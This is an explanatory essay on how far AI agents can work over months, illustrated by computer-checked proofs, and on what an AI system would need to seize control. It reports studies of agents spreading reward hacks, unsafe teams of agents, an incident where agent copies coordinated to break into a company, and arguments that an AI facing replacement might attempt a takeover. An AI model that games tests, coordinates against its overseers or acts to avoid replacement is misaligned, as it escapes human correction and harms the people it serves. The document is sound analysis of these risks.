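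That comparison somewhat understates how useful notes can be, because GPT-2 was too weak to use them well, and better models can do more with the same file. FormaTheoria, an AI system built by a team mostly from Tsinghua University, formalises proofs, which means rewriting them so that a computer can check every step. It keeps a map of each proof, including the approaches that failed, so that it doesn't repeat them. *AI写下近百万行代码* (Han, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a single run that lasted more than nine days, during which the system compressed its notes hundreds of times. In about seven months it formalised four theorems in sequence, each building on the one before. One of them had taken 15 people six years. When the system met something doubtful, it stopped and asked people to decide.

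A longer context would let an agent reread more of the original work instead of a summary, but extra text can cause mistakes. Most of the drop in Qwen3-8B's accuracy came from longer lists of numbers in the question, which added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words). Larger models may cope much better, but an agent that can fit a month's records into its context still may not use them well.

Developers could also train a model further on the records of its own project. This would change the model's weights, which is closer to how a person learns a job. But one project provides few examples to learn from, and the model might learn the project's mistakes along with its discoveries.

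Many agents could instead explore different parts of a problem and share what they find. This works best when someone can use a result without knowing how others reached it, as with a theorem. It works less well for knowledge like the lidar designer's sense of how the device's parts affected one another.

### Fermat in 11 days

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proving about 2,700 intermediate theorems a day.

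The first attempts failed as the argument about learning on the job would suggest. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform called Prove2Me, which maps how theorem statements depend on one another and describes each statement in ordinary language. It also stores the statements separately from their proofs, so an agent can build on a theorem without reading how another agent proved it. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform, describes its projects as "missions" that people and agents can tackle in parallel.

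The company Axiom Math followed in October with a much larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of the finite groups that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Roughly a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the resulting proof was 43 million lines long. The project also had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems it found in the published record, and in one case it had to take a different route from a published argument.

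These projects show that short pieces of AI work can add up to years of expert work, but both had unusual advantages. The proofs already existed, so human mathematicians had done much of the work of dividing the problem. Axiom also gave its agents a blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published alongside the finished proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Lean also rejects every invalid step, so both projects were in the top row of the table of failures caught.

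The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant for the same job thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only about what formalisation can now do. Anthropic similarly contrasts the project with AI's work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. In that case nobody had an existing proof to divide up, but a computer could still check the result, so the perfect checker may matter more than the existing plan.

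### Teams of agents

Few jobs have a checker like Lean, so agents would often have to check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. Each agent or team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to make it catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, although no program could do both.

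With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm when they noticed it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents across the models. Mythos Preview's gap was only three points on another task, which was to write a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation.

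Having agents review every piece of work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to think about safety. This is a serious problem for the calculation with 21 pieces, which assumes that the month's work is right if each day's work is right. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The low scores partly reflect a choice to save money, which conflicted with safety, but a single agent given the same conflict usually made safer choices. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

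Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The rules forbade writing code to get around that test. Agents using one OpenAI model broke this rule 7% of the time when working alone, but 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

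When agents read one another's work, their attempts are therefore not independent, and a fifth attempt may repeat the mistake in the first. But this varies a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

Notes may lose much of what an expert would learn in a month, but Vaid's results suggest that handing work over in notes can also keep bad habits from being passed on. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

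### Which jobs divide well

Some software work is close to the case of the two proofs. A company that translates a large program into another language can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Someone looking for security flaws can show that a flaw is real by building a working attack. An agent that is good at day-long tasks may already be able to do months of such work, as long as someone tests the whole as well as the parts.

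Reviewing ten thousand contracts is also easy to divide, but checking the results takes a lawyer's time. The calculation with 21 pieces is too strict for this kind of job, because a mistake about one contract doesn't ruin the others. A client who can accept errors in 2% of the contracts needs far less checking than someone building a bridge.

Designing a new instrument or starting a research programme is more like the lidar case. Nobody knows the right pieces at the start, and early decisions are hard to check. The same is true of much research on making AI safe. Working with other people adds another uncertainty. METR (2026) points out that an AI with a horizon of several months might be able to do a colleague's job with a manager's usual feedback, or with none, and that METR's tests could not show which.

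Most large projects involve several kinds of work. A team developing a medical device could give agents the software and the data analysis while its engineers decided what to build. But this might save the team fewer days than it delegates. If agents did twenty days of a month's work and left the hardest day to an engineer, that engineer might need weeks to learn the project well enough to do that day's work.

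## What an AI system would need in order to seize control

An AI that tried to seize control would have people working against it and might get only one attempt, whereas an agent that makes a mistake during a month of engineering usually gets another try, and the people around it want it to succeed.

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano described an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems that pursue goals "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do today, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). If Donald Trump wanted to stop them, he would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Takeover capability is the ability of an AI system, or of many acting together, to bring this about against human opposition and make it last. An AI could have this ability and never use it.

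### An ability that depends on the surroundings

Whether an AI could take over depends on the defenses it faces, so no test score marks the point at which it becomes able to. Suppose an AI can break into nine out of ten of the world's important computer networks. The owners then spend a year using the same AI to find and repair flaws. After that, the unchanged AI can break into only one in ten, so it is much less able to take over.

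The capabilities an AI would need to seize control also depend on the other AI systems around it. An AI that could have taken over the world in 2015 might achieve little in a world where rival companies run systems almost as capable, if those systems help people stop it. If they helped it take over instead, people would be worse off than if those systems had never existed.

A third factor is what the AI has access to. A model that only answers questions has far fewer options than the same model managing a company's servers and payments. Companies grant this access because it is useful, usually a little at a time, so a model could become much more dangerous over a year without being retrained.

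An AI would also have to keep running after it took control. Its chips would need electricity, cooling and replacement. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody made new ones, it would have about a third left after ten years, and power cuts would probably stop it much sooner. An AI that got rid of the people who run power plants and chip factories would need robots that could do their jobs. If it kept those people at work, it would need far fewer robots but would have to make sure the workers obeyed.

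### Many copies, acting early or late

An AI company can run many copies of the same model at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. The copies together might therefore be able to take over even if no single copy could.

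Copies of one model may also find it easier than people do to keep a conspiracy secret. If each of a hundred human conspirators has an independent 1% chance of informing on the others, the chance that none of them does is about 37%. With a thousand conspirators, it is about 0.004%. Copies are likely to make similar choices in similar situations, so the risk of exposure would grow much more slowly with their number. But if one copy is inclined to report the plan, most of the others probably are too.

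In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take security tests separately contacted one another, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra, who co-wrote an outside investigation, says in *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026) that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The incident shows that copies can coordinate on something nobody asked them to do, but breaking into a company falls far short of keeping control of something while people try to take it back.

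Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes early from late takeover. An early attempt would come soon after AI had automated the work of an AI company, while people still ran the armies, factories and power plants. A late attempt would come after people had handed much of this over to AI. It would require less ability because the AI would already control most of what it needed. Greenblatt has suggested that the most plausible story may be that humans simply give AI systems everything they need.

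Greenblatt gives several reasons why an AI might do worse by waiting to seize control. Its developer might replace it with a newer model that has different goals. Researchers might learn to detect or correct AI with bad intentions, or governments might agree to slow development down. An AI that expected any of these might act while its chances of success were still poor. A failed attempt would still be dangerous, but it could also give people clear evidence of the problem.

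### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a country, company or AI to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected that a sudden intelligence explosion might give one project such a lead. Many people think a smooth takeoff would not give anyone this advantage, because rivals would always be close behind and could unite against the leader.

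Daniel Kokotajlo challenged this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, he thought Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead did then.

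Leads of that length are common. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. Kokotajlo thought a leading AI project could live on investors' money for several years while it kept its discoveries secret and used everything that others published. It would need more secrets than any other project, but not more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would gain a decisive advantage in this kind of takeoff.

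One reader objected to the example of Germany travelling back in time from 1939 to 1910. Its army relied on foreign suppliers and transport networks that did not exist in 1910, so its ability to fight would soon have collapsed. An AI with brilliant weapon designs could have the same difficulty if nobody had built the factories to make the weapons.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose AI projects find ten ideas a year and the leader is 30 ideas ahead, which is a three-year lead. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the same 30 ideas are a lead of less than four months. By Kokotajlo's reasoning, the leader would need to be about three years ahead at the new speed, or 300 ideas. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost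 as hard as it was to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

This problem disappears if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares such projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second is still three seconds behind. A lead shrinks when most progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, so whether the leader stays ahead depends on how much of the progress it makes in private. Kokotajlo thinks that doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage.

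It is more plausible than it was in 2019 that one company could get far ahead, because AI can now help with AI research and a company can give its best unreleased models to its own researchers. But companies are not good at keeping secrets. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Weak security makes it harder for one company to stay far ahead. It also means that if a company stopped for safety reasons, somebody else might carry on with its stolen work.

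Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight the government if it could gain control of it through lobbying, activism and some dishonesty. Kokotajlo usually imagines that AI systems already control the company by the time this happens. Chan and colleagues add that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might strike first to prevent this. They also note that technology might spread quickly enough to keep power balanced.

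A balance of power between companies or countries would not necessarily protect people from AI. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which AI systems in many places join together and overthrow the old order, much as people do in a revolution. A decisive advantage over humans as a group would be enough for these systems to succeed together, even if none of them had such an advantage over the others.

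Nobody knows how large that advantage would have to be. One of Kokotajlo's readers proposed as an upper limit that an AI controlling more than half of the world's output could probably win by military force alone. The threshold might be far lower, since Cortés had much less than half of Mexico's resources when he arrived. Whether it is lower depends on abilities such as persuasion, which are much harder to measure than output.

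### Numbers, a narrow strength or superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems no cleverer than a capable person could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. For example, if training took 10^30 operations and each copy needed 10^14 operations a second, that computing power could run about 300 million copies for a year.

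Faster thinking would shorten work in which each step depends on the one before, which extra copies can't do. A million copies that think at human speed do as much total work as 20,000 that think 50 times as fast. But the million copies may need a year to work out a plan with such steps, while the 20,000 faster copies need about a week.

But numbers alone don't bring power. Large populations have often failed to overthrow small governments, and the copies would run on computers that someone else could switch off. Karnofsky's argument is strongest if the copies already have money, human allies or equipment that people can't easily reach. The copies would also have to cooperate well. The teams of agents that Srinivasan and colleagues tested often wrote less safe programs than a single agent did, which suggests that adding more agents doesn't automatically make today's AI more competent.

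An AI might instead be superhuman in one field that gives it access to others, most obviously computer security. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos as "nation-state-level". *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework.

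Countries with excellent hackers have not taken over the world. Hackers who break into a power company can cut off the electricity, but controlling a country requires much more. Defenders can use the same AI to repair their systems, and Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence might keep pace in purely digital fields. They also point out that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

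Political skill might help an AI more, because an AI that could win people over would not need to overpower them. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's concern that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the company that made it or the government. Human politicians recruit allies and divide people with quite ordinary abilities, so it is hard to say how much better than them an AI would have to be.

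General superintelligence is the route that depends least on what people have already handed over to AI. A superintelligent AI could make up for a shortage of one resource with another, and it might invent weapons that nobody knew how to counter. But it would still need time to run experiments and obtain unusual materials, and Chan and colleagues say such delays might keep even generally superhuman AI from speeding up technology very much.

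### Would it take months of planning?

Seizing control through sheer numbers seems to need the most sustained planning. Many copies of an AI with ordinary abilities would have to build up resources and allies over a long period, and keep to one plan as circumstances changed. An AI with a single superhuman skill might gain access to a system within hours, but it would need much longer to turn that access into lasting control. A superintelligence might finish its planning in an afternoon, but that planning would still count as months or years of work on METR's scale, which measures how long a human expert would need.

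A takeover also looks harder than other projects of the same length. In ordinary work, people can catch a mistake and let the AI try again, but in a takeover a mistake may lead them to shut it down. To have a 90% chance of completing 20 stages without retries, the AI would need to succeed at each stage about 99.5% of the time. If it could safely retry each failed stage once, about 93% would be enough.

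An AI also couldn't practice taking over the way it practices programming, by attempting thousands of problems during training. It would have to rely on skills it had learned from other tasks, against opponents who would react to what it did. This is a good reason to think that AI could do months of software engineering before it could plan and carry out a takeover from start to finish.

However, the AI might attempt a takeover even if its odds were poor. If it expected its developer to replace it next month, it might prefer a 5% chance of success to none. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one success. In practice, the first failure would probably make later attempts harder by alerting people, but only if they recognised it as a takeover attempt.

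The calculation also assumes that the AI has to complete every stage itself. People may complete most of them for it by putting AI in charge of computer systems, then supply chains, then parts of the police and army. Each decision could be sensible on its own, and no AI would need to have planned the sequence. A coup normally depends on the cooperation of officials and soldiers, and Chan and colleagues warn that automating state functions reduces how many of them are needed. After that, an AI might be able to take control in a single short action. So an AI could become able to take over without being able to plan over months, if people had already handed it these systems.

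### Christiano's forecast for the coming year

Christiano gave his most alarming forecast in November 2026, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He thinks that if nobody slows down, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that AI companies will, within a year, build superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He puts the risk of an actual takeover in that year at around 10%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He told his audience in Toronto that the risk over three years at full speed is something like 50%. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

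The one-in-three figure is compatible with the 10% because it covers only what AI companies could build if they didn't slow down. The 10% also accounts for the chance that they do slow down, or that they build superintelligence and it doesn't take over.

Christiano worries about the short term mainly because AI is doing more and more of the work of AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is "three months or six months or 12 months away". He also cites the hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced within about a month, and METR's study of Anthropic. In his Toronto lectures, he described AI going from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. If world output soon rose as sharply, this would be a fast takeoff by his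 2018 definition.

Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He expects a superintelligence to be good at learning from real experience after training, so it would not need to have already run a factory or negotiated with a general.

If he is right, the data centre needs only enough varied work to produce an AI that learns very quickly, not a realistic copy of the world. The weak point is that nobody has shown that skill at mathematics and code leads to skill at politics or running an industry. Arvind Narayanan's point about self-driving cars applies here too, because some lessons can be learned only from failures in the real world. But an AI that learned as much from one such failure as a person learns from a hundred would need far fewer of them.

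### Why others expect more time

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says he differs from Christiano mainly over whether better software alone could set off an explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives that a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's 20%, if spread evenly over the three years, would be about 7% in the first year, roughly a fifth of Christiano's figure for superintelligence. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

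That would leave much more time to strengthen defences, but it does not imply that a superintelligence could not take over. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well AI systems that far outnumbered and outthought people would treat them. Patel reports that they still agreed that society needs a plan.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object more directly to the idea that enough intelligence can overcome every obstacle. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. The argument is strong for new drugs, which need clinical trials, but an AI trying to seize control would not wait for regulatory approval. Its remaining obstacles would be physical ones, such as the time it takes to build factories, and resistance from people who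 don't want to be ruled by it.

They also want society to put much more effort into resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm whether or not the AI is well behaved. Stronger defences could raise the level of ability an AI would need to take over. For example, a country that could run its electricity grid by hand would be harder to hold to ransom. Such preparations take years, though, so they would help much more on Erdil's timetable than on Christiano's.

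Their best evidence concerns work that nobody can check automatically. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A takeover is about as open-ended as a project can be, so rapid progress in mathematics may be weak evidence of whether AI could carry one out. But an AI might not need to be good at research in general if people had already given it most of what it needed to take over.

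Dan Williams, a philosopher sympathetic to the sceptics, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that their best arguments show at most that change will be slower and less extreme than people like Christiano expect. Predictions of the largest transformation in history are usually wrong, so it is reasonable to start out doubtful. But forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one. That is a reason to be less confident in low estimates of what AI will be able to do, though the Olympiad had a fixed set of problems and, unlike a takeover attempt, no one trying to shut the AI down.

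## Which comes first: AI that does months of expert work or AI that could take over

AI might become able to do months of expert work years before any system could seize lasting control, or it might gain both abilities with a single new model. It might even become able to take over first, if people give it control of enough power plants and armies. The order matters most for AI safety research, because systems that can't yet take over could help people prepare for ones that can.

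In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to radically improve how people deal with the danger from AI, provided they can get it to do the work. Any attempt it made to disempower humanity would still have at most a trivial chance of success, given the measures people take to stop it. Dealing with the danger includes making new systems safe, judging how risky they are, and holding back when the risk is too high. Helping rival governments check each other's compliance with a treaty would therefore count, as would doing technical research. Carlsmith thinks help with agreements might require less ability than help with research, so the sweet spot could begin earlier for some kinds of work than for others.

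Carlsmith uses the term "spicy zone" for the stage at which AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. The danger grows as the systems gain more and easier ways to take over, or as fewer of them would have to cooperate. People could still get useful work from AI at this stage, but only if they had already learned a good deal about giving AI the motives they want.

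The sweet spot is also a natural time to slow down. Suppose governments can agree on only one six-month pause. If they use it too early, humans will do most of the research during the pause. If they use it in the sweet spot, a large AI workforce can work on safety for those six months. If they wait until the spicy zone, the AI they have during the pause could take over. Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter, since an early pause might give governments practice that makes a later one easier. And if a company races towards AI that could take over while promising to stop just short of it, people have good reason to doubt the promise.

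He is not sure that anyone will benefit from a sweet spot. AI may already be able to take over by the time it is very useful, in which case there would be no sweet spot. AI might also improve so fast that it passes through the sweet spot in weeks, or people might fail to get good safety work out of systems that are capable of it. He also worries that AI will learn to automate capabilities research long before it can do equally good safety research.

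One reader objected to treating capability as a single scale and pointed out that different companies would be at different places on it. Carlsmith had listed both as simplifications in his previous essay. The point about companies matters in practice because one company could still be in the sweet spot when a less careful competitor moves past it.

### Does useful research require dangerous planning?

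Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo had the first of a series of online conversations in September 2021, which later included Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano. Ngo suggested that AI could help people work out how to align more powerful AI before it became good enough at pursuing goals to decide to take over. He thought that even if some level of intelligence does bring that danger, there was probably "a lot of space" between that level and human intelligence.

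Yudkowsky replied that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but couldn't, with a few changes, drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thought that research and seizing power also have more in common than people realise. As in his argument about apes and humans, he pointed out that people prove theorems with brains that evolved for other work. Someone who doesn't know which methods of thought research and seizing power share will tend to imagine that they take separate abilities.

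Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead people in the other direction, because those who don't know how several abilities work may lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that somebody who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain areas that serve them, for example, would expect anything that can see to be able to hear too.

Ngo's positive case starts from evolution. Natural selection shaped people to compete for power within their tribes but did very little to make them good at science. An AI as good as Einstein at science should therefore be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Ngo adds in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI has solved several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less general ability than people had expected. This is a good reason to expect some gap between AI that can do expert work and AI that could take over, though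 AI safety research lacks the fixed rules and small board of chess.

They came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns and searching very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. If one computer-checked proof could save the world, he would immediately make theorem-proving AI the main line of research. He thought using AI for other science was more dangerous, because people have to understand and judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments. Designing experiments means choosing actions for their consequences, as planning a coup does.

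Ngo thought these were matters of degree, since an AI that finds patterns in data from a particle collider needs much less understanding of how to affect the world than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI would be meaningfully less dangerous if it only analysed data from a machine it had neither built nor run, but he could see no way to save the world with such an AI.

The mathematical results of 2026 fit what they agreed on. AI has proved theorems that people could not, and there is no sign that the same systems could take over. The agents of 2026 also match fairly well an AI that Ngo imagined in the conversation, which was trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would be excellent at understanding the results, but after a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because nobody had trained it to remember things for that long. Such an AI could do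 a great deal of research but would be poorly suited to a long campaign for power.

Yudkowsky doubted that a limit of this kind would hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens, worked on passages of about 4,000. He would not have been surprised by another factor of ten. If the ability to stay on track grew in the same way, an agent trained on 16-hour tasks could work coherently for about a month, even though no one had trained it to. But reading a longer passage is much easier than running a longer project, so the example shows only that the gap could close without anyone intending it.

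### What the training of 2026 suggests

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky restated the argument about red and blue cars. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that this point was wrong in the way that matters. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on training for particular kinds of work, and their models improve much faster at the work they practise than at everything else. This spending would make little sense if useful skills always brought the dangerous ones with them.

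A reader replied that specialised training puts a model only slightly ahead in one field. Companies still have to improve the whole model to get a large gain, and models that become good software engineers also become good lawyers. The reader added that programming is itself one of the abilities to worry about, because it speeds up AI development. Models are much worse at the conceptual research that alignment needs, and they are harder to train for it because nobody can check the answers quickly.

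If this reader is right, the abilities could arrive in a bad order even though they are separate. AI would become very good at improving AI while it was still poor at making AI safe, which is Carlsmith's worry about uneven progress. Another reader disagreed, saying that automated safety research has already produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research. Many safety experiments need little computing power, so an AI can make more attempts on the same budget. One objection is that these results are not typical of the work needed to align superintelligence. The second reader answered that AI could build on such research to automate work that is harder to check.

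Ngo and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about how much of the skill of doing research is also skill at gaining power. The evidence so far suggests that AI at roughly human level can be good enough at research to be useful without being equally good at gaining power. It is much weaker evidence about AI well above that level, where Yudkowsky was most confident. He thought an AI trained mainly on mathematics to the level of a "village idiot" would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

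### Does the help have to be decisive?

Yudkowsky could accept that weak AI is safe and still think it would do little good. He expected that for between three months and two years, only a few companies or governments would have AGI. After that, so many would have it that one of them would run a version powerful enough to destroy the world. To survive, people would have to use one of the early systems to prevent this, a step he calls a "pivotal act". His usual example is building microscopic machines that melt the world's advanced AI chips. He uses it to show how much power he thinks a pivotal act requires, and doesn't propose doing it.

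Yudkowsky argued that no weak system could do anything so decisive. If such a task didn't require superintelligence, people could already do it, and he knew of none they could do. When Ngo proposed weaker and safer kinds of AI, Yudkowsky kept asking what anyone would do with them. If a rock could save the world, he said, "I can build you a very safe rock." In *AGI Ruin*, he accordingly sets a low standard of safety. He would accept an AGI that completed a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

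The step from "people can't do it" to "weak AI can't do it" is doubtful. People may have failed to solve a problem because too few have worked on it for too short a time. A million AI workers, none cleverer than a good human researcher, might succeed where a few thousand people have not. They would still fail if the problem requires an idea that no number of such workers would find.

Christiano rejected the idea of a pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that AI could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research and producing convincing demonstrations of the risk. Well-behaved AI could also take up the easy opportunities for money and influence that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. None of these has to be decisive. Carlsmith takes the same view and calls it a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Christiano also pointed out that a company able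 to melt the world's chips could dictate terms to every government, so governments would treat the plan as a threat to their existence.

Small improvements can add up. If five independent measures each remove a fifth of the risk that remains, together they remove about two-thirds of it. But Yudkowsky worries that many projects will each get a chance to cause the disaster. If twenty projects each have a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Halving the risk at every project only lowers that to 64%. Gradual help would have to make each project very safe or keep the number of projects small.

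Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what it would take to make the world safe, and only partly about what weak AI can do. If the world can become safer a little at a time, AI can start doing useful work early, possibly long before it could take over. If safety requires an overwhelming act, AI can't do the useful work until it is roughly capable enough to take over, even if its abilities have grown smoothly.

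### Why research ability might come first

Christiano also gave reasons to expect AI to be better at research than at gaining power. Companies mainly train it for research and give it tools designed for that work. Many copies can work together on a research project, whereas a single system would often have to manipulate people on its own. People are also easier to surpass at research, because evolution prepared them to persuade one another but hardly at all to do science. Christiano therefore thought, though only weakly, that an AI with roughly human abilities could be far better than people at research while still ordinary at persuasion.

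He doubted that AI would hide its usefulness until it was ready to act. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, so training selects against systems that hold back. Before an AI could invent weapons that overwhelmed humanity, one capable of slightly less impressive engineering should already have transformed research or caused a more ordinary catastrophe.

Christiano expected early systems to complete large projects by combining skills they had learned on short tasks that gave quick feedback, at first with a lot of human help. On this view, the useful interval can begin before any AI has a time horizon of several months. It begins once the work can be divided well enough and someone can check the pieces, as with the proofs of 2026.

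Christiano predicted that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. METR's study suggests that Anthropic has roughly reached that pace on well-specified tasks, so people can begin to test the prediction. The public evidence is thin, and readers of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagree about what it shows. If capabilities keep accelerating while alignment research continues at roughly its old pace, his case for a useful interval will be considerably weaker.

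Even if Christiano is right about the order, the interval may be short. In the same essay he agreed that AI systems might disempower people in an abrupt coup. He thought less than a year would pass between AI working only in research and AI controlling everything, including armed robots everywhere. He expected AI to take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable, with a real chance that it would take only months. Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that AI would spend less than five years near human level before it could destroy the world. These estimates overlap, so the two could agree on the timing and still disagree about whether that time would be useful.

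A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* points out that plans to use AI against the danger also depend on stopping at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more capable than people. If nobody interrupts the process, that system may soon build its own superintelligent successor.

### How much work the last stretch takes

Ryan Greenblatt expects AI to do a very large amount of work before it is overwhelmingly powerful, because AI research gets harder. Suppose a company has just automated all of its AI research and needs 40 million researcher-years of further work to build an AI that nobody could resist. If 5% of its total effort goes to safety, it will do two million researcher-years of safety research before then. Running the AI workers ten times as fast would shorten the time this takes but wouldn't change either amount of work.

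This partly eases the worry that takeoff will be fast. If the last stretch is hard enough, six months could contain more research than the entire history of the field. But if it takes little work, there will also be little safety work. The top of Steven Byrnes's range for brain-like AI is thirty person-years, and a 5% share of that for safety is 1.5 person-years. The same share of the millions of person-years in *AI 2027* would be at least 50,000.

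Greenblatt made rough estimates for a company that puts 5% of its resources into safety and has AI that can replace people in all safety research and run it well. He guessed that more than 100,000 such systems, each working for the equivalent of 20 years, would eliminate most of the remaining risk. That is at least two million researcher-years. If the systems ran at 40 times human speed, they would need half a year. He thought there was about a 65% chance that far more capable AI would arrive within that half-year, but the safety workforce would also improve during that time, so it might need only a few weeks. Overall, he put the chance that safety would keep up at about 80%, assuming the first systems were trustworthy. He admitted that the model was badly oversimplified.

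A critic noticed that Greenblatt had earlier mentioned a million AI systems working for 100 years each, which is 50 times as much work, and thought it very unlikely that anyone could get that much safety research from AI without a substantial slowdown. Greenblatt replied that the larger figure was an example of an amount that would take the field far beyond its present methods, and that the difference was within his margin of error. An estimate that can vary by a factor of 50 supports the claim that the interval might contain enough work, but it gives much weaker support to any particular probability that it does.

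Another difficulty is that safety research may get harder for the same reasons as capabilities research. If small experiments reveal little about large models, both kinds of research go slowly. Each year of AI labour would then tend to achieve the least in the scenarios where AIs do the most work before they could take over. Greenblatt mostly agreed. There could be exceptions. For example, if intelligence has a simple core, capabilities might advance quickly while alignment remained hard.

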